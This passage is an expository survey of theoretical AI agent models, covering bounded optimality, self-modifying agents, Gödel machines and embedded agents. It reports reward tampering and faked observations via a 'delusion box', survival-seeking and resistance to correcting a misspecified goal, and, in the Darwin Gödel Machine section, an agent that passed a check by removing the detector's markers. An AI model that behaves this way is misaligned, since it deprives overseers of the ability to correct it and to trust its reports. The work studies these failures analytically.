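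Another reply is that data can correct a bad prior. The designer could train the agent before it acts on its own and use its updated beliefs as the new prior. In the online discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, one participant doubted that training could remove a dogmatic belief. The proof confirms this doubt if the training data come only from following $\pi$, because such data never change the relative weights of $\nu$ and $\xi$.

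Data that include deviations refute $\nu$. But suppose that training lasts for $T$ cycles, and replace $\nu$ with an environment that matches $\xi$ during those cycles whatever the agent does, and punishes deviations from $\pi$ only afterwards. Mixing this environment with $\xi$ gives another universal prior, and the training data do not reduce this environment's weight. For any given prior, a long enough training phase helps, because the total weight of threats that begin after cycle $T$ shrinks towards 0 as $T$ grows. But no length of training is enough for every universal prior. In the discussion, a participant similarly conceded that training might take "ridiculously long" from a bad start, which leaves a vaguely defined range of good universal priors.

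Someone also has to collect the data on deviations. If the agent collects them, the results on irreversible harm apply. If they come from a mentor or a record of human behaviour, the agent's beliefs depend on what the mentor or the recorded people tried, and the prior is no longer neutral. A later section discusses priors learned from large datasets.

Even a natural universal Turing machine or well-chosen training data would not restore asymptotic optimality. Orseau's theorem covers every fixed prior over all computable environments, and an agent's beliefs after training are another such prior.

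### Bounded optimality and the designer's distribution

Bounded optimality is explicitly defined relative to the designer's distribution over environments. It is also defined relative to a given machine, so it already includes the interpreter in Bennett's argument.

This does not protect the designer from a bad choice. If the designer uses a dogmatic prior for the policy of doing nothing, doing nothing achieves a value within $\varepsilon$ of the highest possible, and almost any machine can run a program that does it. Limits on computation restrict which programs the designer can choose from, but they do not correct the distribution used to evaluate them.

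A designer with a specific task can often check the distribution. For a mail sorter, for example, the designer can measure how often letters arrive and how accurately each network reads addresses. No comparable measurement could establish how much weight to give each computable environment, because an agent acts in only one of them and sees only part of it.

Weaker standards, such as Pareto optimality, also become informative when the set of environments is narrower. In the earlier deadline example, procedures A, B and C took 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and the slower ones had higher quality. Compare a program that runs B, A and C in that order with one that runs only B and C. The shorter program has C's answer after 12 seconds and the longer one after 14. The shorter program does better for deadlines between 12 and 14 seconds, and the two do equally well for all others. The longer program is therefore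 not Pareto optimal, and the designer can reject it without knowing how likely each deadline is. The designer couldn't reject it this way if the set included all computable environments, because some of them reward the agent for running A second.

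## Agents that can rewrite their own program

A self-modifying agent is one whose outputs include the program it will run next. Any program in ordinary computer memory can in principle overwrite its own instructions, so a designer who cannot find the best program might start with a mediocre one and let it improve itself. The agent then needs a way to tell whether a new program is better, and it has to keep judging programs by the goal the designer gave it.

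### The best self-modifying program

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, combine the Legg-Hutter measure with bounded optimality. In each cycle, a policy may use at most $t$ steps of computation and $l$ bits of memory, which have to hold both its code and its data. From the latest observation, the policy $\pi_k$ produces an action $a_k$ and the policy $\pi_{k+1}$ that will run in the next cycle. If it exceeds the limits, default outputs take their place. The value of a policy after history $h$ is

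$$V(\pi_k, h) = \sum_{a_k,\,\pi_{k+1}} \pi_k(a_k, \pi_{k+1} \mid o_{k-1}) \sum_{o_k} \rho(o_k \mid h a_k)\,\bigl[\gamma_k\,u(h a_k o_k) + V(\pi_{k+1}, h a_k o_k)\bigr]$$

Here $\rho$ is the distribution over environments, $u$ is a utility between 0 and 1, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight of cycle $k$. The final term is the value of the successor $\pi_{k+1}$, so a policy gets credit for the programs it turns into. The optimal agent is the initial policy with the highest value:

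$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^{t,l}} V(\pi_1, \epsilon)$$

where $\Pi^{t,l}$ is the set of policies within the limits and $\epsilon$ is the empty history.

Because $\pi_k$ receives only the latest observation, it has to write anything worth remembering into its successor. In most cycles, the successor might be the same program with one more observation stored in it. Orseau and Ring suggest using the universal prior for $\rho$, adjusted by whatever the designer knows about the world. With that prior, no program can compute which policy is best, but the best policy is itself a program that runs within the limits and, unlike AIXItl, doesn't have to run rival programs or prove claims about its value.

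In principle, allowing an agent to modify itself does not raise this optimum, because the maximum already covers every initial program that fits on the machine, including those that later rewrite themselves. Orseau and Ring think it is reasonable to read Russell's definition of bounded optimality in the same way. The programs in that definition can store instructions in their internal state and follow them.

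Some of the best programs may still rewrite themselves. Suppose the memory holds 1,000 bits and a program needs a 400-bit routine only once, to calibrate its sensors. Overwriting the routine afterward frees 400 bits for data. But a designer who could search all 1,000-bit starting states would find the overwriting program without treating self-modification as a special ability.

Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this sense. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps revising its estimates of how good each action is. Its behaviour in a given situation changes over time, but the rule it uses to map histories to actions stays the same.

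### Self-improvement as speed

In *Gödel Agents in a Scalable Synchronous Agent Framework*, Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers distinguish adaptation from self-improvement. An agent adapts when past observations lead it to a better action for the same situation. It improves itself when an internal change lets it find the same action sooner. Self-improvement has no value in AIXI's setting, where the environment doesn't change until the agent acts. In their model, the environment keeps changing while the agent computes, as it does in Russell and Subramanian's, and the agent's previous output stays in effect until it produces a new one.

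They also propose a standard that needs no prior. An agent's loss in an environment is the best available agent's score there minus the agent's own score, and a "Gödel agent" is one whose largest loss over all the environments is as small as possible. Suppose that agent X scores 10 in one environment and 0 in another, Z scores 0 and 10, and Y scores 6 in both. The largest loss is 10 for X and Z but 4 for Y, so Y is the Gödel agent. A designer who gave the first environment a probability of 0.9 would prefer X, which would average 9 to Y's 6.

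In a preliminary simulation, Zimmermann and colleagues used 500 random environments and drew 100,000 random agents for each number of internal states. The smallest worst-case loss fell as the number of states increased, but each extra state reduced it less than the one before.

The choice of environments still matters. Suppose that, for every possible first action, the set includes an environment that gives zero reward forever after that action and the maximum reward forever after any other. Then every deterministic agent has the largest possible loss, and the standard is as uninformative as Pareto optimality over all computable environments.

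### When the environment can read the code

The argument that self-modification adds nothing assumes that the environment responds only to the agent's actions. If the environment can also read the agent's code, two programs that act identically may receive different rewards.

Orseau and Ring use this to show that no agent can be asymptotically as good as every other agent in all environments. For any reinforcement learner, some environment always gives a reward of 0 to an agent with that learner's code and 1 to every other agent. The guarantees for Thompson sampling in the previous section don't cover this case, because they apply to environments that receive only the agent's actions as input.

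An agent may also gain by letting others see that it has changed. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* that an agent whose utility function others can partly observe might change it to become better at bargaining, making promises or resisting blackmail. For example, a trader might hand over goods only to a robot whose code guarantees payment, so a robot that merely intends to pay would have to install such code to get them.

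In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) studied agents modelled on AIXI that can change their own code, in environments that can read that code but not change it. They asked whether such agents would ever modify themselves to their own detriment, and introduced a test called the Simpleton Gambit. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent can get more reward than it could in any other way, but only by turning itself into a program that can only repeat a default action. A utility maximiser accepts, and if it was wrong about the offer, it can no longer do anything about the loss.

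Orseau and Ring compared four types of agent, and the definitions of their utility functions indicate what would tempt each one:

- A **reinforcement-learning agent** counts future rewards whichever program receives them. If it now earns 0.6 per cycle and believes that the change will bring 1 per cycle or nothing, it accepts once the probability of payment exceeds 0.6.
- A **goal-seeking agent** has reason to accept if the environment will then bring about the goal sooner or more reliably than the agent could.
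- A **knowledge-seeking agent** values observations that rule out many hypotheses. It could accept if the environment offered information that it could not obtain in any other way.
- A **prediction-seeking agent** is harder to assess. If the program itself has to output the predictions, the simpleton will usually fail. If the utility function calculates them from the history, the simpleton can score well in a predictable environment.

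All four agents would be maximizing their utility functions correctly. Those functions place no separate value on remaining capable, so the agents give up their abilities whenever the expected utility of doing so is high enough.

### When the environment can overwrite the code

In Orseau and Ring's later model, the environment can also rewrite the agent's program. In each cycle, the agent proposes its next program and the environment determines which program runs. The proposed program may run unchanged, a human may replace it with faster code, or an accident may destroy it. An agent in this model can in principle predict such events, whereas the definitions of AIXI and AIXItl place their code beyond the environment's reach. The computer that runs the agent is still outside the environment, a restriction that the next section removes.

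The environment may also be able to change the agent's memory. Orseau and Ring found that in certain environments only genuinely random behaviour is optimal for such an agent. For example, suppose an agent must choose the left door and then the right one, but the environment erases its memory in between and both choices look the same. A deterministic program picks the same door twice and always fails, while a program that flips a coin succeeds a quarter of the time.

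Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, combine write access with a "delusion box", a device that lets the agent replace its own observations. They first consider an agent whose code is safe. A reinforcement learner sets its reward to 1, and does so at the latest when its probability that the box exists exceeds

$$\frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

where $\bar r$ is the reward it expects without the box. For $\bar r = 0.5$, this is a probability of two thirds. A goal-seeking agent can need much less evidence, because its utility halves with every cycle of delay. If the real goal takes 10 cycles and the box can fake the necessary observations in 2, a probability above $2^{-8}$, or about 0.4%, is enough.

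Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the code. They compare the four agents with a survival agent, whose utility is 1 in each cycle where its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

| Agent | With the delusion box | When its code is also at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | sets its own reward to 1 | acts like the survival agent |
| Goal-seeking | fakes evidence of success | looks for a safe place to use the box, or pursues the real goal |
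| Prediction-seeking | shows itself a predictable sequence | also comes to resemble the survival agent, but the box hides information about danger |
| Knowledge-seeking | avoids constant use, because its own inputs teach it nothing | still seeks information, but more cautiously |

The result for the reinforcement learner comes from a special case in which the agent's program is either the original or a simpleton, and the box can fake the reward without hiding the rest of the observation. The original program always sets the reward to 1, and the simpleton always leaves it at 0. Reward therefore depends only on whether the original code survives, which is the survival agent's utility.

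Even the survival agent may learn too little to protect itself. Ring and Orseau describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one cycle, then restores it, whenever the agent takes a certain action. After enough deletions, the agent stops exploring, as AIXI does, and never tries the action again.

Ring and Orseau present most of these results as informal arguments rather than theorems. The agents are incomputable, and the model gives them an infinitely fast computer. The results show what follows from each utility function when an agent optimises it perfectly.

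### Which value functions preserve a goal

An agent might also damage its goal without outside pressure. Everitt and colleagues study agents that can choose a new policy or utility function in every cycle. They show that the outcome depends on how the agent calculates the value of such a change.

Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. The interface has a bug, and the agent can use it to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Everitt and colleagues compare three ways to value this action:

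$$Q^{\mathrm{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[u_{k+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\bigr]$$

$$Q^{\mathrm{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[u_k + \gamma V^{\pi}\bigr]$$

$$Q^{\mathrm{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[u_k + \gamma V^{\pi_{k+1}}\bigr]$$

A hedonistic agent evaluates each future cycle by the utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will keep choosing its actions. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function but recognizes that the new policy will choose its actions.

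Suppose that the agent earns an average of 0.6 per cycle by playing well and that $\gamma = 0.9$. Keeping its goal is then worth $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$. If it changes its utility function, its later self has no reason to play well, and suppose that it earns only 0.1 per cycle from the following cycle on. By the original utility function, the change is really worth $0.6 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.5$. The three agents assign these values:

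| Value function | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change because it expects a utility of 1 in every cycle. Everitt and colleagues prove that such a change is optimal for a hedonistic agent, whatever its original goal. The realistic agent refuses the change. The ignorant agent sees no difference between making the change and not making it, so it may ruin its performance by accident.

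Their theorem about realistic agents is more general. If the initial policy is optimal for the realistic value function, every policy the agent later adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function in every situation the agent actually reaches. Suppose the agent adopts a successor that would act worse after some possible percept. The agent gives every percept a positive probability, so the successor has a strictly lower expected value than the original policy, and an optimal agent would not have chosen it. The same argument applies in every later cycle.

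Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but this left open whether other optimal policies make harmful changes. The theorem rules out such changes for realistic agents. These agents can still make harmless rewrites, such as a faster routine that leads to the same actions, so the designer does not have to penalize self-modification in the utility function.

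The theorem assumes that neither percepts nor utility depend on the agent's modifications. An environment that reads the agent's code can break this assumption. A realistic agent that believed the Simpleton Gambit's offer would accept it, because it would expect the modification to increase utility as measured by its original utility function. The theorem also doesn't cover changes to the agent's inputs, so the chess agent may still tamper with the program that reports the rewards, even though it keeps its utility function.

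Everitt and colleagues point out that preserving the original goal can be a problem. If the designer specified the goal wrongly, a realistic agent will resist correction. If the agent is supposed to learn its utility function, it may rewrite itself to stop learning. It may also remove an exploration rule such as Thompson sampling, because exploration usually lowers expected utility under the agent's current beliefs.

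### What a Gödel machine has to prove

A realistic agent has to know how a rewrite will affect all its future actions, but it doesn't have time to evaluate every possible future. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine searches for a proof instead. Its initial program contains an ordinary problem solver, such as Q-learning, and a proof searcher. The axioms describe the machine's hardware, its current program, what the designer knows about the environment, and a utility function that covers future reward.

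The proof searcher generates pairs, each containing a candidate proof and a program that would carry out a rewrite. It stops when it has proved that running the rewrite now leads to higher expected utility than keeping the current program. The machine then runs the rewrite.

The proof must account for the reward lost during the switch, not just show that the new program is faster or plays better. Suppose that the machine's expected reward is 100 units if it continues as it is, and would be 110 if the new program could start immediately. The rewrite passes the test if the time spent switching loses 5 units, which leaves 105, but fails if it loses 15, which leaves 95.

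Schmidhuber calls these rewrites globally optimal. A machine that keeps its program also continues to search for other rewrites, so the 100 units already include whatever it would gain from finding a better one later. The proof therefore shows that the machine should switch now rather than wait. If the axioms are true, the machine won't accept a small improvement that would block a larger one.

This is a much weaker property than bounded optimality. The machine may never find a provable rewrite, in which case it keeps its initial program, even if that program is mediocre. Gödel proved that any consistent formal system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, and the statement that a rewrite is useful may be one of them. A proof is also only as reliable as the designer's axioms about the environment.

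### Trusting a successor

A further obstacle arises when the new program will make its own decisions by proof. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, examine it in a model similar to Orseau and Ring's. Suppose that an agent uses a formal system $T$ and wants to install a successor that will take any action that $T$ proves safe. To approve the successor without checking each action in advance, the agent would like to prove, for every action $a$:

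$$\text{if } T \text{ proves that } a \text{ is safe, then } a \text{ is safe}$$

A theorem by Martin Löb states that if $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$", then $T$ can prove $\varphi$ itself. The agent can therefore prove this principle only for actions that $T$ already proves safe. If $T$ could prove the principle for every statement, it could prove that 0 = 1 and would be inconsistent.

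The agent could use a stronger proof system to approve a successor that uses a weaker one. For instance, $T_3$ might prove that everything $T_2$ proves about safety is true, and $T_2$ might do the same for $T_1$. But each rewrite leaves the agent with a weaker system, and after a few rewrites no weaker system remains for the next successor.

According to Fallenstein and Soares, an agent whose reasoning about its successors is too powerful becomes inconsistent and may approve obviously bad changes, while one whose reasoning is too weak cannot approve obviously good ones. This problem need not stop every rewrite. To replace a slow sorting routine, for example, the agent can prove directly that the new routine returns the same lists in less time. The problem is greatest for the changes that would benefit a self-improving agent most, which produce a successor that can discover things its predecessor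 could not.

### Testing instead of proof

In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues dropped the requirement of proof and tested each rewrite on programming tasks. They started with a simple coding agent, made of a language model and code that lets it read and edit files. The agent can change this code, including its tools and instructions, but the language model stays the same.

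The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round, it selects a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent examines records of its failures, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to produce a new agent. The system then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Weaker agents stay available as parents, because a change that doesn't help at first may lead to a useful one later.

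Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, which asks agents to fix reported problems in public software projects. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Variants that kept no archive, or whose self-editing ability stayed fixed, improved less.

These scores are evidence about the tested tasks only, whereas a Gödel machine's proof would cover the agent's whole future. By chance, an agent that truly solves half of all tasks will typically score 3 or 4 percentage points too high or too low on a sample of 200, and picking the best of many agents favours lucky ones. Such errors are too small to explain a rise of 30 points, but they can decide which of two similar agents looks better. SWE-bench tasks also come from public repositories, so a language model may have seen some of the solutions in training. A better model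 can raise scores as much as better code around it. In the month the paper appeared, Anthropic reported scores above 72% for its new Claude 4 models on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark.

An agent can also learn to pass the test without doing what the test was meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the detector relied on.

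*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) changes how the system selects parents. Wang and colleagues found that an agent's own score poorly predicts how good its descendants will be, so they estimate an agent's promise from the combined results of all its descendants. They prove that, under certain assumptions, knowing this promise exactly would be enough to reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions. In practice, the system can only estimate it from a limited number of tests.

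## Agents whose computation is carried out by their environment

A program can affect the world by computing, before it takes any action. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, gives the example of an agent facing a box of ten prizes. The agent may take one prize, or it may do a very long calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. A thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. Completing the calculation gives off too much heat, so the agent gets nothing, even if it then decides to take only one prize.

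A model in which the environment receives only the agent's outputs cannot represent this example. Letting the environment rewrite the agent's code is not enough if a separate computer still runs that code. Orseau and Ring first moved the agent's code and memory into the environment, and then had the environment perform the agent's computation too.

### Moving the code and memory

The first step produces the model from the previous section, where the agent proposes its next program and the environment determines which program runs. Orseau and Ring call an agent in this model space-embedded. Because the environment can read and write the agent's whole memory, actions and observations no longer need separate channels. For example, a robot's program can raise an arm by writing a command to a part of memory that the motor reads, and the camera can write its image to another part.

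Let $\pi_k$ be the entire contents of the agent's memory in cycle $k$, including its code, and let $\pi'_k$ be its proposal for the next cycle. The value becomes

$$V(\pi_k, h) = \sum_{\pi'_k} \pi_k(\pi'_k) \sum_{\pi_{k+1}} \rho(\pi_{k+1} \mid h')\,\bigl[\gamma_k\,u(h'\pi_{k+1}) + V(\pi_{k+1}, h')\bigr]$$

where $h$ is the sequence of earlier contents and proposals, and $h'$ is $h$ followed by $\pi_k$ and $\pi'_k$. The first sum covers the proposals that the program might make, and the second covers what the environment might do with them.

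For example, suppose a program proposes to stay as it is. The environment leaves it intact with probability 0.98, engineers replace it with a faster version with probability 0.01, and an accident erases it with probability 0.01. If these outcomes have values of 10, 12 and 0, the proposal has an expected value of $9.8 + 0.12 = 9.92$. A proposal that also stores a backup copy could have a higher expected value, because it might reduce the damage from an accident.

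Orseau and Ring point out that a Gödel machine could be set up to accept new code from outside if the code came with a proof that it was useful. They regard this as a restricted form of external modification, since changes caused by accidents or made by engineers do not normally come with proofs.

### Why no agent is best in every environment

Orseau and Ring's argument about environments that can read an agent's code also applies to space-embedded agents. For any reinforcement-learning agent $\pi$, some environment always rewards every agent except $\pi$, so $\pi$ never becomes as good as the others.

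The environment could do this by comparing the agent's code with a stored copy of $\pi$ in the first cycle and recording the result, so rewriting itself later would not help $\pi$. A copy of $\pi$ with one extra instruction that never runs would behave identically and receive the maximum reward.

Every action brings $\pi$ the same reward, so $\pi$ acts as well as it can from its position, which is all that the earlier definitions of asymptotic optimality require. It still cannot match agents with different code, and this failure has nothing to do with exploration or bad decisions.

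Bounded optimality withstands the argument because it compares programs by their average performance over environments. The hostile environment has to contain a description of $\pi$. If $\pi$ is 1,000 bits long and has no shorter description, the environment's weight under the universal prior is about $2^{-1000}$, up to a constant factor, and hardly affects the average. An environment that penalizes every program longer than 500 bits has a much shorter description, so it could affect which program is best.

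### Moving the computation

A space-embedded agent still depends on a device outside the environment that computes its proposals instantly, however long the calculation. Its code may even be incomputable, like AIXI's policy. Orseau and Ring remove this device by replacing the term $\pi_k(\pi'_k)$ with a probability supplied by the environment. The environment then determines both what the program outputs and what happens to that output, so the two sums merge into one:

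$$V(\pi_{1:k}) = \sum_{\pi_{k+1}} \rho(\pi_{k+1} \mid \pi_{1:k})\,\bigl[\gamma_{k+1}\,u(\pi_{1:k+1}) + V(\pi_{1:k+1})\bigr]$$

Here $\pi_{1:k}$ is the sequence of memory contents from cycle 1 to cycle $k$. The best space-time-embedded agent is the initial program with the highest value:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi_1 \in \Pi^l} V(\pi_1)$$

where $\Pi^l$ is the set of programs of at most $l$ bits.

The definition needs no time limit because $\rho$ already describes how much computing the environment does for the agent. A slow processor, a flat battery and an overheated circuit are all events with some probability under $\rho$. The agent can also change its own hardware, for example by earning money and buying a faster processor, and it gets credit for the result. The definitions of AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine cannot represent such a purchase.

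The length limit $l$ applies only to the initial program. From the second cycle on, the environment determines how much memory the agent has, so a short program could grow into a much longer one. Without the limit, there might be no best program of finite length, because each additional bit could store useful information about an environment unknown to the designer. Orseau and Ring interpret $l$ as the number of bits that programmers are prepared to write.

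| Model | Can the environment rewrite the code? | What runs the code? | Limits in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-modifying | no | a separate machine | time and memory in every cycle |
| Space-embedded | yes | a separate device of unlimited speed | none |
| Space-time-embedded | yes | the environment | length of the initial program |

Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the environment as a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine uses this tape as ordinary working memory. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the agent in this picture as only a collection of bits on the environment's tape.

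### A pattern that has to survive

Orseau and Ring's main example uses a cellular automaton such as John Conway's Game of Life. The Game of Life takes place on an infinite grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live, and every other cell dies or stays dead. A glider is a group of five live cells that travels diagonally across the grid.

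The designer fills in a square of $l$ cells, and the cells outside it may start in any state. Part of the square contains a particular pattern, called the agent's "heart". Utility is 1 at each step when the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Gliders from outside can destroy the heart, so the best initial square is the one whose heart survives for the most steps on average.

If a glider hits an unprotected heart with probability 1% in each step, the heart lasts about 100 steps on average. If the surrounding cells stop 90% of gliders, it lasts about 1,000 steps. Small patterns called eaters can absorb a glider and return to their original shape, but only if the glider arrives along certain paths. Orseau and Ring expect that a large enough square might have to learn about its surroundings and react to them intelligently.

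The Game of Life is deterministic, so the initial state of the grid determines every later state. In this example, $\rho$ represents only the designer's uncertainty about the cells outside the square. As with a bounded-optimal program, the winning square may contain nothing that represents the utility function, which here is survival.

### What is left of bounded optimality

Like bounded optimality, the definition guarantees that a best program exists but gives no method for finding it. For a 100-by-100 square of cells, the designer would have to choose from $2^{10{,}000}$ (about $10^{3010}$) patterns.

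The larger change in the space-time-embedded version is that $\rho$ has to describe the machine as well as everything around it, including how the hardware might fail and who might tamper with it. Russell and Subramanian gave the designer a fixed machine $M$, so the behaviour of each program followed from known rules. Orseau and Ring concede that their definition might be a step backward from Russell's for a narrow task, because it hides the exchange of actions and observations, which makes an agent's behaviour harder to analyse.

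The agent's boundary is also less definite. The designer's square is the agent in the first step, but the heart may later drift to other cells or mix with its surroundings. Orseau and Ring therefore describe the later $\pi_k$ as a window onto whatever part of the environment the utility function evaluates. If utility were the number of live cells in the whole grid, the window would cover the whole grid. A square that launched an endless stream of gliders might then score well, although what later happened inside the square mattered little.

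Orseau and Ring see this as an advantage because it lets them ask questions that are taken as settled in the usual framework, such as where an agent ends and what it means for one to die. They do not answer these questions, but the designer can still rank initial programs, since the ranking depends only on $u$, $\rho$ and the discount weights.

They also say that the framework avoids the problem of self-reference. An agent that calculates the consequences of its actions changes its environment by calculating, so it has to predict its own calculation. The definition avoids this by ranking programs only by their results. But Fallenstein and Soares show that the problem returns when an agent has to use a proof to justify its choice of successor.

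In Fallenstein and Soares's procrastination paradox, an agent wants a button to be pressed but doesn't care when. It can press the button now or wait, and if it waits, it will face the same choice with the same code. If it trusts its own future reasoning, it can argue that its later self will either press the button or have proved that someone eventually will, so waiting seems safe. The agent repeats this argument at every step and never presses the button.

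An agent that trusts its own reasoning less avoids the paradox but again has difficulty approving useful successors. Fallenstein and Soares describe a partial solution that uses an endless sequence of proof systems, each of which proves that the next is sound for a restricted class of statements. The class includes claims about a limited period, such as "the agent does not destroy the world in the first million steps". An agent can then justify any number of rewrites, as long as it can express the safety of each one in this form.

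### The missing distribution

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls the framework elegant and credits it with covering every way an agent might be embedded or change. But he objects that it gives no way to calculate $\rho$, and concludes that it is "not the basis of a solution". Soares similarly objects that the definition requires a distribution that already expresses our beliefs about the world, so it does not explain how an agent should learn about a world that contains it.

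Orseau and Ring admitted that "we greatly lack insight into $\rho$". Their adjusted universal prior defines $\rho$ but provides no usable numbers.

A universal prior with a limit on computation still excludes the world that contains the predictor. Soares describes a predictor that considers only environments that run for at most $t$ steps per turn. The predictor has to simulate many such environments, so it runs for more than $t$ steps itself. The world that computes the predictor must also run for more than $t$ steps, so the predictor gives that world a probability of zero. A designer who calculated $\rho$ in this way would have the same problem. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that versions of AIXI based on reflective oracles, which the next section explains, can model environments as complex as themselves, but they still assume unlimited computation.

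Hibbard proposes that an agent should learn a model of itself. An agent with limited resources can't calculate what it would do with a faster computer, because the simulation would be too slow to keep up with the environment. But it can learn from its history how its results depended on its resources. If earlier increases in memory led to better decisions, the self-model can predict a benefit from the next increase. The agent can compute these predictions, but Hibbard accepts that its models will only be approximate because its history and resources are limited.

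Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, keeps the space-time-embedded definition and supplies a formula for $\rho$. He replaces programs with "mind-states", which are encodings of a brain's condition at one moment. A universal machine running a random program prints a sequence of mind-states, and the agent considers only sequences that contain its present one. It does not know its position in the sequence, so it averages over all positions and gives simpler position numbers more weight. He derives the expected utility of being in mind-state $a$ as

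$$V(a) = \sum_b w(b \mid a)\,u(b), \qquad w(b \mid a) \approx 2^{-K(b \mid a)}$$

where $K(b \mid a)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints mind-state $b$ when given $a$, and the approximation ignores constant factors.

This answers the objection that $\rho$ has no formula, but not the practical objection, because no program can compute the weights. Leuenberger says that finding efficient approximations would require a new direction of research. The formula also uses what the agent knows in its present state, whereas a designer choosing an initial program would need to use their own knowledge.

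### An agent inside a larger computation

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) start from the same picture but ask why an agent should keep learning instead of settling on a fixed policy. One existing answer, the "big world hypothesis", is that the world is too large for any agent to learn completely. Earlier formal versions of this hypothesis imposed an explicit limit on the agent's memory or computation. Lewandowski and colleagues instead derive the limit from the agent's position inside its environment. They remark that earlier work on embedded versions of AIXI did not study learning under limited capacity.

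A universal-local environment can simulate any algorithm, and every part of it changes by the same rule, which depends only on nearby parts. The Game of Life is an example. A cell's next state depends on the current states of the cell and its 8 neighbours, and its state two steps later depends on those of the cell and the 24 nearest cells. To predict one cell 100 steps ahead, an agent may need to know the states of more than 40,000 cells.

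An embedded agent is a finite region of this environment with input cells, output cells and internal cells. One function calculates the outputs from the inputs and the internal state, and another updates the internal state. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the input cells are the only outside cells that can affect the internal ones over some number of steps, the ordinary division into agent and environment applies. The region then behaves like a policy with memory, and the rest of the grid behaves like a partially observed environment. The location of the cells sets the boundary, so it doesn't depend on a utility function or move with a pattern that drifts away, as the heart in the glider example might.

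The agent's capacity is finite because it has finitely many internal states. An agent with ten internal cells, each live or dead, has 1,024 states, so if its inputs stay constant it must begin to repeat itself within 1,024 updates. The agent also needs many cells to represent one input and many steps of the environment to complete one step of its own, so it cannot observe its world in full detail or at full speed.

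### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues propose that such an agent should maximise a quantity called interactivity. Let $b_{\text{past}}$ be the record of the agent's inputs and outputs so far, and $b_{\text{future}}$ the record of the next $T$ steps. Then

$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(b_{\text{future}}) - K(b_{\text{future}} \mid b_{\text{past}})$$

Interactivity is high if the agent's future behaviour is complex on its own but easy to describe given its past. An agent that outputs 1,000 zeros scores close to 0 because its behaviour is simple. An agent that outputs 1,000 random bits also scores close to 0, because its past does not help describe them.

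Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent's highest possible interactivity is at most its capacity plus a constant, and at least a fixed fraction of its capacity minus a constant. More capacity would therefore allow any finite agent to be more interactive. They also speculate that interactivity measures an agent's ability to keep adapting.

The definition allows a counterexample to that thesis. Suppose an agent stores 1,000 random bits and outputs them repeatedly. After the first round, the next 1,000 bits take about 1,000 bits to describe on their own but very few given the past. The agent scores close to 1,000, nearly as much as its capacity allows, but learns nothing. The proof that an automaton should not stop learning doesn't exclude this agent because, in that proof, any change of internal state counts as learning, including advancing the counter that keeps the agent's place in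 the string.

No program can compute $K$ in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with the errors of a predictor inside the agent. They compare two copies of the predictor over the same future steps, one frozen and one that continues to learn. Interactivity is the total squared error of the frozen copy minus that of the learning copy. If the frozen copy has squared errors of 4, 4 and 4, and the learning copy has 4, 1 and 0.25, interactivity is $12 - 5.25 = 6.75$.

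This version does penalise the repeating agent. Once its predictor has learned the string, both copies make the same predictions and the score falls to 0. The two versions give different results because the original definition compares the agent's past experience with no experience, while the practical one compares further learning with what the predictor has already learned. The theorem that an agent must keep learning to maximise the practical score follows almost directly from this choice of baseline.

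### Experiments on self-prediction

The experiments had no external environment. The agent was a neural network that received its previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers, and produced the next one. A separate linear predictor forecast the discounted sum of future actions. At each step, Lewandowski and colleagues simulated the next ten actions, calculated interactivity from the predictor's errors, and adjusted the network to increase it. The network therefore had to produce actions that the current predictor would get wrong but could quickly learn to predict.

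Each layer of a deep linear network only multiplies and adds. In a ReLU network, the most common kind of nonlinear network, each layer also sets negative values to zero. In a comparison of the two, the linear network kept its interactivity high, and its actions resembled a slowly changing wave. The ReLU network's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure.

Wider linear networks did slightly better, and deeper ones did much better, though the deeper networks' scores fluctuated more. Several linear layers in a row are equivalent to a single one, so the extra depth did not let the network represent more complicated functions. Lewandowski and colleagues attribute the gain to deeper networks being able to change the function they compute more quickly.

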